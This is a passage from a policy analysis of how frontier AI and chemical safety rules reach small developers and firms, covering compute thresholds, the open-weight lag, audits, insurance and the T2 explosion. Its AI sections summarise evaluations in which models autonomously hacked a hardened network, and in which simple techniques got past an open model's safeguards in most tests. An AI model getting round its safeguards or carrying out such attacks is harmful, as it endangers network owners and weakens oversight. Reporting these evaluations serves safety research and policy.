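The lag used to be longer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025. But the lag is not shrinking on every measure. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months, and AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap in hacking ability has "broadly held" since July.

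The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

None of these figures compares large developers with small ones. Amazon makes the best US open-weight model, and the leading Chinese ones come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. A firm of 12 people could not train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could download the model on the day of release and adapt it. Its lag is mostly the time until a bigger company releases an open-weight model with the capability.

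Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, helps developers that are behind catch up. Learning from finished answers takes less compute than discovering them, and the developer's compute records do not include the compute used to train the stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names distillation and fine-tuning as possible ways around a compute threshold, and notes that regulators depend on developers' self-reported figures. However, a developer that relies on distillation will seldom be the first to reach a dangerous capability, because distillation copies what a stronger model can already do.

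A capability may also cost less to use once it reaches an open model. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first takes C₁ operations, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of r each year. It drops below a fixed threshold K after t years, where

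t = ln(C₁/K) / ln r

If a capability first took 10^27 operations and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, that compute drops below 10^26 operations after about 2.1 years. A company could then build a model with that capability without becoming a frontier developer under California's law.

The answer depends on the rate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a factor of 2.8, from a 2024 study of language models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

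| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to drop below 10^26 | Time to drop below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

The last row assumes that training compute falls as fast as model size. It probably falls more slowly, because developers often train small models on more text. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests, so the scores may overstate what small models can do.

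Still, the computation needed to match an individual model has sometimes fallen below the thresholds much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, and gives it an ability score of 147. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one eighty-sixth as many. By these estimates, Grok 4 was well above California's threshold, and Kimi K2.5 was below even the European one.

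That comparison is too extreme to use as a yearly rate. Epoch AI labels the compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, both scores are uncertain by several points, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, also a speculative figure. If that estimate is right, the flagship model of one of the largest developers was below California's threshold.

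A training run the size of the one for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would cost about $10 million at the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Many start-ups could raise that much. But the figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and a newcomer would probably have more failed experiments than Moonshot did.

### Whether the gap will close

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with fixed budgets, whose models they call "meek", will eventually come close to matching the leaders. They start from a rule about a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls as training compute C rises:

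L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, A is a constant, and α is about 0.155. Multiplying compute by ten therefore removes about 30% of the loss that is still avoidable. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what remains, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

Better chips and better training methods help everyone. In the paper's model, they make a fixed budget worth about 3.9 times as much compute each year. The leader also increases its spending, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If both start with the same compute C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is

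ΔL = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

The gap grows at first because the leader improves faster, then shrinks because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove while the follower is still improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years, then falls to a little under half of its peak by year ten and about 6% by year 20. An older estimate of α puts the peak at about ten years, so a society relying on this model would not know whether to expect convergence soon or much later.

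Past data only partly support the theory. Gundlach and colleagues found that the test scores of the best models at a fixed low price had quickly converged with those of the best models overall. But the gap between open models of a fixed size and the leading models seemed to be constant or growing. The researchers were also unsure whether the theory would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such models are no longer just approaching the limits of human text.

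*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that all three researchers also worked on, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap always closes eventually, because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by only about 3% as C rises from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

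The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a leading model gets 1% of steps wrong and a cheaper one gets 2% wrong. If a task needs n correct steps in a row and ε is the error rate, the chance of success is

(1 − ε)^n

The leading model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and the cheaper model has an even chance of completing one of 34. If both error rates fall tenfold, the leading model can complete about 690 steps with the same even chance, and the cheaper model about 350. The difference in accuracy per step shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, but the difference in task length grows from 35 steps to about 340.

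Both kinds of measure matter for dangerous capabilities. Once a model can reliably guide a beginner through a harmful task, further improvement may add little danger, and Fogelson and colleagues expect that many developers could eventually reach that point. A lasting lead would matter more for dangers that depend on how many targets a model can attack, how fast it works, or whether it can overcome defenders who are also improving. The theory therefore supports the fourth premise best for harms that need only a fixed level of skill. Even for those harms, it allows the gap to widen for years before many developers reach that level, especially if the leaders keep their best methods secret.

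Open models have recently been catching up with closed ones on the length of task they can complete, a measure with no upper limit. Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. Either the trends will not last, or spending on compute is not the main constraint on open models.

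### Sudden jumps at the frontier

A lag of a few months can mean a very large difference in what models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

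*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the success rate rose from zero to 100%.

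Developers behind the leaders have not matched this result. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. For now, the most serious hacking risk comes from a few very large developers.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a much smaller difference on short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The theory about measures would predict this, since two models that score almost the same on single steps can differ greatly on a long attack. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability includes the ability to attack hardened targets. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but AISI thought its own results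 supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

Large jumps in capability don't necessarily keep followers behind for long. In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would reproduce the jumps that two closed models had made in April. By the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June.

### Narrow models

A specialised model can be among the best in its field with far less compute than a general one. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, to train ESM3, a protein-design model it announced in 2024. In 2025 the nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters that was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10^24 operations.

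These examples show that small organisations can build advanced biology models, but not that such models are dangerous. A design on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone turns it into a real substance or organism, which takes skill, materials and a laboratory. Arc also trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. No frontier AI law required this precaution, and another small developer might not take it.

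General models may help more than specialised ones with the practical steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. If a person's main difficulty is laboratory work rather than design, the largest developers' models may add more risk than a specialised one. The case that narrow biology models could cause severe harm is therefore plausible but still largely theoretical.

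Another field offers firmer evidence of harm from a narrow model. DeepNude, a 2019 app, turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nude images. According to Puri, it was based on pix2pix, a lightweight image model that runs on widely available hardware, and copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion. The harm to a victim can be severe, but it affects one person at a time and does not meet the laws' definition of a catastrophe. A duty to publish a safety framework would hardly have helped, because the app was working as its maker intended. A ban on the product would address the harm more directly.

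### Ordinary models in careless hands

Some harmful uses of AI need very little computing power. Puri divided real disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into the text, images and audio that each would need to generate. He measured the computing needed for each task on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Because the size of a campaign is uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many different assumptions.

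Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. A cluster of ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the upper estimate of what any campaign needs. This is good evidence that a lack of computing power would not stop anyone, but weaker evidence that the campaigns would succeed, because Puri assumes that models of this size are good enough and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved it.

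The study also gives a reason not to deal with these harms by lowering compute thresholds. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch a lot of legitimate business and research. And the person causing the harm is usually a user who already has the model, so new duties on its developer would come too late.

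The total damage can still be large. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023. This exceeds the state laws' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but the figure combines many separate frauds, and there is no breakdown of how many involved AI.

A developer's carelessness matters more when its model is powerful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from Z.ai that can carry out complex hacking tasks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but did not work against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic published the study and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an outside evaluation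 that reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2.

The duties on large developers could do some good in a case like this. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and others can remove the safeguards. Requiring the company to assess the model first would make it consider the danger while it could still choose not to publish. A firm that only adapts a published model has no control over the original's release, but it can decide whether to release its own version.

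Ordinary chatbots have led to lawsuits against companies of very different sizes. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a start-up, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 parents in California brought a similar case against OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son. These allegations were unproven, but they suggest that a chatbot maker of any size may face this risk.

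Many of the best-documented incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) come from the largest developers. When OpenAI discussed its upcoming Astra model in August 2026, it said that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", referring to an earlier security incident at a site where developers share models. Money and specialist safety staff do not rule out such incidents, just as Morton International's resources did not prevent a runaway chemical reaction.

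A list of known incidents cannot show which size of developer is safer. The largest companies run more agents, look harder for problems, and have more legal duties to report them. A small firm might not notice an incident, or might have no reason to tell anyone. The EPA's accident data had the same weakness. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of agent work at developers of every size, and no such figures appear to exist.

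### Whether the lag gives enough warning

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way by first giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that models with similar abilities had reached the public.

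After a software flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in a popular browser after the developer had published fixes but before users received them.

Defences will be ready in time only if

N + P < G

where G is the lag, N is the time it takes to notice the new capability, and P is the time it takes to prepare. If the lag is six months and testers need two months to recognise a danger, defenders have four months left. That is enough to update most software, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals or water companies. It took AISI five months just to build the network that the Astra models broke into, according to Constantin, which is about as long as the lag itself. Preparing for a biological threat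 could take much longer, since people have to develop, test and manufacture any new vaccine.

The lag gives no warning if a small developer is the first to build a dangerous narrow model, or if someone misuses a model that is already common. Even when a large developer reaches a dangerous capability first, outsiders have less time to prepare if the developer keeps it secret while followers catch up.

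The record of actual catastrophes is more reassuring. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they cautioned that this did not prove the models safe. The absence of such misuse is still evidence against the most alarming predictions about the models of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has been available to download only since November 2026.

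## Ways to reach small operators

The remedies below are grouped by the gap they address, because closing one gap can leave another open. Listing more chemicals would not have taught T2's owners how to test a reaction, and they could have learned how without being required to pay for the test. Some of the remedies have good evidence behind them, but that evidence is seldom about explosions.

### Redefining reactive hazards

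In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA to extend PSM to dangers from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions. The CSB left the exact definition open, so OSHA could have selected processes by industry, accident history, or a measurement such as the heat a reaction gives off. The CSB asked the EPA to make a similar change to RMP.

In a 1997 draft, OSHA had considered extending its list to chemicals with an NFPA instability rating of 2, one step below those already covered, but it withdrew the plan in 2001, citing "resource constraints and other priorities." Even a list of every chemical rated 1 or higher would have missed most of the 167 accidents in the CSB's 2002 study. The CSB reports that 60% of them involved chemicals rated zero or not rated at all, and only 10% involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

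The request then made no progress for years. ISHN reported that Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the CSB, said the board was "disappointed" that OSHA had not indicated when it might decide. In 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, OSHA invited comments on revising PSM, and the CSB repeated its request. OSHA consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, but did not publish a proposed rule. The EPA told the CSB that it intended to review its list with reactive hazards in mind. In May 2026 the CSB (2026) still listed its recommendation to the EPA as open.

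The CSB also wanted OSHA to be able to add chemicals and change thresholds more quickly, without rewriting the whole rule. California's SB 53 has no such process either.

### New Jersey and Europe

In 2003, five years after Morton's reactor burst in Paterson, New Jersey extended its chemical accident law to reactive hazards, a step the federal agencies had not taken. The law lists individual reactive chemicals and, separately, functional groups, which are arrangements of atoms that can make a molecule reactive when a firm mixes it with something else. Coverage also depends on the total quantity on a site, so a firm can't avoid the law by dividing its stock among several processes.

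The threshold for a mixture depends on its heat of reaction, falling from about 13,100 pounds for a mixture that releases 100 to 200 calories per gram to about 2,400 pounds for one that releases more than 1,000. Heat of reaction is a much closer measure of the danger than flashpoint is. T2's mixture could have released roughly 1,200 joules (290 calories) per gram. The threshold for such a mixture is about 8,700 pounds, and T2's reactor held more than 12,000 pounds.

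But most of that heat came from the reaction that T2's owners did not know about. The intended reaction released only about 50 calories per gram, below New Jersey's minimum, so an owner who considered only that reaction would have concluded that the law did not apply. A better definition therefore helps most when someone has already done the right test. The mixture would also have had to contain one of the listed functional groups for the law to apply.

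It is hard to show that New Jersey's rule has prevented accidents. The CSB's study found about eight serious reactive accidents a year nationwide, so a single state would have too few for a convincing comparison of the years before and after the rule.

The European Union's Seveso directive sorts sites into two tiers by the substances they hold. A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities and write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. The authorities must inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they have set a schedule based on risk.

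A site with several dangerous substances can qualify even if it holds less than the threshold of each. If q is the quantity of a substance and Q its threshold, the site qualifies when, within a group of similar hazards,

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Two substances, each at 60% of its threshold, add up to 1.2, which is over the limit of 1, so the directive covers the site. The directive also counts dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, which the US lists for RMP and PSM do not.

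Seveso might still not have covered T2. Its lower-tier threshold for flammable liquids held above their boiling point is 10 tonnes, and T2's reactor held between five and six. The reactor alone would not have brought the site under the directive, though the toxic product in storage might have.

| Rule | What it measures | T2's first production step |
|---|---|---|
| PSM | Listed chemicals, flammable gas and liquid, explosives | Not covered |
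| RMP | Listed chemicals | Not covered |
| New Jersey | Listed chemicals, and mixtures by functional group and heat of reaction | Covered only with a listed functional group and a full estimate of the heat |
| Seveso | Quantities of named substances and hazard classes | Probably below the threshold |

Seveso's lower tier requires much more than SB 53's. A small European chemical firm in the Seveso tier has to plan how it will prevent an accident and can expect inspections. California requires neither a prevention plan nor inspections for a frontier developer with little revenue.

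### The EPA's 2024 rule and its 2026 proposal

While the reactive-hazard request was pending, the EPA debated what to require of sites that RMP already covered. Its administrator signed a stricter version of the RMP rule on February 27, 2024, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. The rule required refineries and chemical plants in the strictest of RMP's three tiers to study safer technologies. It also required sites to hire an outside auditor after one reportable accident and gave certain employees the authority to stop unsafe work. Several of these duties are not due to begin until May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

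In March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or weaken much of it. The EPA argues that no specific data show that these duties reduce accidents. The CSB objected in May that cancelling them before companies have fully carried them out makes it impossible to measure whether they work. The CSB's argument is stronger, because a lack of results from duties that have barely started is weak evidence against them, but the CSB has no specific data showing that they reduce accidents either.

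The EPA estimates that its proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, including about $169 million from no longer requiring existing plants to adopt safer technology. The 2,257 small private firms the proposal might affect would save an average of $87,400 each over ten years, or under $9,000 a year. That is a modest sum for a chemical manufacturer, though a few firms may save much more.

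Outside audits are among the cheaper requirements because only sites that have had an accident need one. Abolishing them would save about $7.5 million a year, or an average of about $650 for each of the roughly 11,500 sites under RMP. The EPA's alternative is to require an audit only after two accidents within five years, and to end that requirement after a decade.

The CSB illustrated this with Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana. A toxic release killed a worker there in 2021, an explosion released chlorine and hydrogen fluoride in January 2023, and another release seriously injured a contract worker in June 2024. Honeywell had audited the plant itself every three years. Under the 2024 rule, an outsider would have done the 2023 audit and might have found the problem before the third accident. Under the two-accident version, an outside audit would not have been due until 2026. The example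 shows that timing matters, but not that an outsider would have found what Honeywell's own auditors missed.

RMP also has a lighter tier, which the EPA designed partly for simpler processes at smaller businesses. Firms in this tier don't have to review changes before making them. That may be sensible for a cold store with a standard ammonia system, but not for a firm like Synthron, where managers enlarged a recipe to fill one customer's order. The tier excludes processes under PSM and those in certain industries, so most reactive chemistry that RMP covers should fall outside it.

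In late September 2026, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the EPA's cuts as proposals. The environmental law group counts more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths at RMP sites since 2004. Its count excludes the four deaths at T2, and neither the 2024 rule nor the 2026 proposal would have brought T2's reaction under RMP.

The Trump administration had also moved to eliminate the CSB before a chemical tank failure killed 11 people in Longview, Washington, in May, as Ludwig reported in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (2026). Without the CSB's investigators, it would be even harder to learn from accidents at firms the rules don't cover.

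### Triggers based on what a model can do

Testing what a model can do is the closest AI equivalent to measuring the heat of a reaction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It bases the definition on capabilities rather than compute or spending because capabilities are more directly related to risk. It also discusses adding separate thresholds for particular dangers, which could cover a biology model that scores badly on everything else. Of the proposals so far, this most directly addresses AI's hazard-definition gap.

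A definition that covers only the most advanced models of the day leaves out less advanced ones, even if they can do everything that worried regulators two years earlier. A fixed test of a dangerous ability would avoid this, but someone would have to keep the test secret, up to date and hard to cheat.

The larger difficulty is that tests come after training. A chemist can heat a few grams of a mixture before anyone builds a plant. A developer can train a small version of a model first, but some abilities appear only in the full-sized one, so tests on the small version may miss them. The developer then learns whether the law applies only after it has paid for the training. That is soon enough for duties that concern release, but it may be too late for duties to protect the model from theft or to control its use inside the company.

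A capability trigger also requires somebody to test models that turn out to be harmless. One way to limit the expense is a cheap screening test for many developers, followed by a full assessment for the few whose models show something worrying. If screening costs s, a full assessment costs F, and a fraction p of models need one, the average cost per model is

s + pF

If screening cost $20,000 per model and a full assessment cost $1 million (both invented prices), and 2% of models needed an assessment, the average cost would be $40,000 per model. Chemical laboratories similarly use quick tests on tiny samples to decide which reactions need more expensive tests. Whether this would work for AI depends on whether a cheap test can catch most dangerous models, and there is little evidence on that yet.

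Brundage and colleagues also mention setting the initial threshold broadly and letting technically skilled officials exempt firms quickly. This would work only if the government had enough such officials, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering few companies because they believe it does not.

### A basic duty on everyone

In principle, a general duty closes the hazard-definition gap and the size-threshold gap. The EPA's 2026 proposal would leave its general duty clause unchanged. Complying with that clause or OSHA's costs a careful firm little, but neither clause specified what T2's inexperienced owners should do.

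Britain deals with this by adding a specific task to the general duty. Every employer must assess the risks of its work, and an employer with five or more workers must write down the significant findings. Under this rule, T2, which had 12 workers, would have had to produce a document that an inspector could ask to see. Its owners might have written only about fire, but an inspector who knew reactive chemistry could at least have noticed that the document left out the risk of a runaway reaction.

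There are AI proposals of both types. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. Developers could be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or to give adequate warnings. This resembles a general duty clause and is vague in the same way. It also has the judgment-proof problem when the developer is small.

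The European Union's AI Act is closer to the British approach. Its basic tier requires developers of general-purpose models, whatever their revenue, to document how they trained and tested a model and the results. The European Commission's guidance uses 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, so the requirement doesn't cover some of the models that small firms are most likely to adapt.

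A written record is a sensible minimum because the work of keeping one grows with the amount of testing a developer has done. But a law that only required developers to document their tests could reward a firm for doing none. The law would also need to name a few dangers that every developer must at least consider, and require developers to state in writing which of those they did not test for.

### What changed in degree courses

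After T2, the CSB addressed its recommendations only to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and ABET, the body that accredits US engineering degrees. It asked them to add reactive hazards to the chemical engineering curriculum, and asked the institute to promote its process safety certificate to students. It sent no new recommendations to OSHA or the EPA.

Since the 2012–13 academic year, ABET's criteria have required chemical engineering programs to cover the design, analysis and control of processes "including the hazards associated with these processes." This was an improvement on 2006, when few departments required a process safety course. But the criteria do not require a separate course or mention runaway reactions, so a department can comply with a few lectures.

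Education also works slowly. If engineers have 40-year careers and graduate at a steady rate, about a third of those working in 2026 will have studied under the new criteria. The criteria don't cover chemists, and one of T2's two owners was a chemist. The reform will probably help most at firms that hire young engineers and listen to them.

### Simpler methods and shared data

OSHA tries to reach existing small firms more directly. In its guide for small businesses, OSHA says a firm with a simple process can use a "what-if" checklist instead of a full HAZOP. Trade associations supply ready-made hazard analyses for common systems, such as ammonia refrigeration and water treatment, and firms adapt these analyses to their sites. A paint maker whose batches differ only in pigment may be able to analyse one representative batch.

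These shortcuts suit most of the small sites in the EPA's accident data, which were largely wholesalers, waterworks and sewage plants. They are a poor fit for T2, because OSHA warns that reactive batches can be very sensitive to small changes in quantities or conditions and may need individual study. Nobody could have written a template for T2's process without knowing about the diglyme.

OSHA's free consultations may be the most useful service for a firm like T2. Consultants from state agencies or universities visit small and medium-sized firms in confidence, and their visits do not lead to citations or fines, so an owner can ask a naive question without risk. But an owner has to request the visit, and T2's owners did not follow up on the advice they had already paid for.

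A shared database could have helped with the other half of the knowledge gap, the information that larger firms have and small ones lack. The CSB asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two chemical trade associations to build a public collection of reactive test results. The institute supported the idea but met legal and financial obstacles, and the CSB dropped its request to the institute in 2008. By 2014 the associations had not acted on theirs. The industry body CCPS did publish a guide to managing reactive hazards within about a year of the CSB's study, so companies were apparently more willing to share methods than test results.

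Large AI developers could share what they learn in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to pass on good practices, and think lessons from the most advanced systems could improve safeguards for weaker models that run into the same risks later. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell firms that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, with the same open-source exception.

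Sharing hazard information may be riskier in AI than in chemistry. Telling T2 that sodium reacts with diglyme at 390°F would have made an explosion less likely and helped almost nobody to cause one. Publishing exactly how a model can help with a biological weapon might help someone trying to build one more than it helps a small developer, and AI companies already withhold some details of this kind. A practical approach would probably be to give a small firm tests and recommended safeguards privately, once it proves who it is, without explaining the underlying danger in full. The sharing would also have to be quick, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

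### Inspections

Where a rule applies but nobody checks compliance, the obvious remedy is to send an inspector, and there is unusually good evidence that inspections reduce injuries. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-hazard industries at random for inspection, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) could compare them with similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no sign of lost jobs.

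The study covered single-location firms with more than ten employees, so its findings are relevant to firms like T2. But it measured ordinary injuries. An inspector can see a hazard like an unguarded saw, but can detect the risk of a runaway reaction only from test data that the firm may not have.

For AI, ARI proposes that government examiners visit a handful of large developers, both on a schedule and when an incident report or a whistleblower gives them cause. Extending only the second kind of visit to smaller developers would cost little, judging by the EPA's figures for audits after accidents. But these visits would come too late for any firm whose first serious incident is a catastrophe. Several of T2's batches overheated before the explosion, but the company would not have had to report them even if RMP had applied, because nothing harmful escaped.

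### Auditors, and who pays them

Private auditors can add to the number of inspectors, but a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a solution with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people check a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The auditors were measuring smoke and waste water, which a second visitor can measure again, but a judgement about a company's safety culture is harder to check.

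Brundage and colleagues worry about the same conflict of interest in AI. They list insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as alternative payers, without recommending any of them. They also acknowledge that a start-up that can't manage even the least demanding type of audit might decide not to launch its product. That may be the right result for safety if the product is dangerous, but it is a pure loss if it is harmless.

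A levy on developers could pay for audits of firms that need them but can't afford them. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it into a fund, they would raise $100 million a year, enough for 200 audits at $500,000 each. A regulator could spend the money on auditing the most dangerous developers, whatever their revenue. Large developers would then be paying for checks on their smaller rivals, which they might resist or welcome.

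Even with funding, auditors would be scarce at first. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations working on frontier AI safety probably employed only a few hundred people worldwide. ARI said in August that no healthy market of independent verifiers existed. Auditors also tend to have few assets compared with the companies they examine, and might refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits. A small developer with a dangerous model could then be unable to find an auditor.

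When a firm adapts someone else's model, auditing the original model may be a better use of resources than auditing the firm. Brundage and colleagues point out that improvements to the underlying model benefit everything built on it. They would count a firm as a developer in its own right if it significantly extended the model's abilities, regardless of how much compute it used. But their proposal is mainly for closed models and offers much less for open-weight ones, whose safeguards a small firm can remove.

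### Insurers

Insurance premiums can make even a judgment-proof firm pay for its risks in advance. The best evidence comes from petrol stations, many of which are small businesses. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks out of a state fund. It then ended the fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20%.

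Insurers could set premiums for those tanks because there were thousands of them, leaks were common, and age and construction predicted which would leak. None of this is true of a one-off chemical process or a new AI model. An insurer with no data may charge everyone the same, which gives nobody a reason to be careful, or may refuse to insure the risk at all. Some insurers already exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit AI insurance, but this would reach small developers only if they had government contracts.

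Compulsory insurance would go further, because a small firm that no insurer would accept could not operate. Insurers would in effect decide who may build a model, which is a lot of power to give to companies that know little more about the subject than the regulator does. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for common, measurable harms, such as fraud or data theft, than for rare catastrophes.

### Clients, platforms and computing providers

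A small firm can be hard for a regulator to find, but its customers and suppliers already know where it is. In the chemical industry, a rule could require any company that contracts out hazardous work to pass on its test data and check that the contractor can control the process. CCPS published voluntary guidelines on this in 2000. Complying can take very little work. Clearon would have had to find one paper in its own files before sending work to Optima Belle, and Lyondell's three visitors to MFG Chemical would have needed a better checklist.

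A legal duty would be stronger if the client also shared liability for an accident, because the client could no longer save money by using a contractor with few assets. But clients might respond by sending longer documents instead of better ones. Optima Belle received plenty of documentation, but it included a badly wrong decomposition temperature.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how some platforms that host open AI models already restrict or remove models that break their rules. A platform could also require a safety document from any developer, however small, before publishing a powerful model. But the developer could upload the model elsewhere, and removing it later would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

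Computing providers deal with customers before training begins. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. This would have revealed very large training runs by unknown firms, but not most of the small developers discussed here.

A provider could look for smaller runs, but with limited success. A modern data-centre chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^24 operations, about the size used for a leading biology model, would occupy 1,000 chips for 29 days. A provider would notice that customer. Fine-tuning an open model with 10^22 operations would take 100 chips about three days and look like any other job. In both cases the provider knows how much computing the customer bought, but not whether the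 customer is training a model to design proteins or to recommend films.
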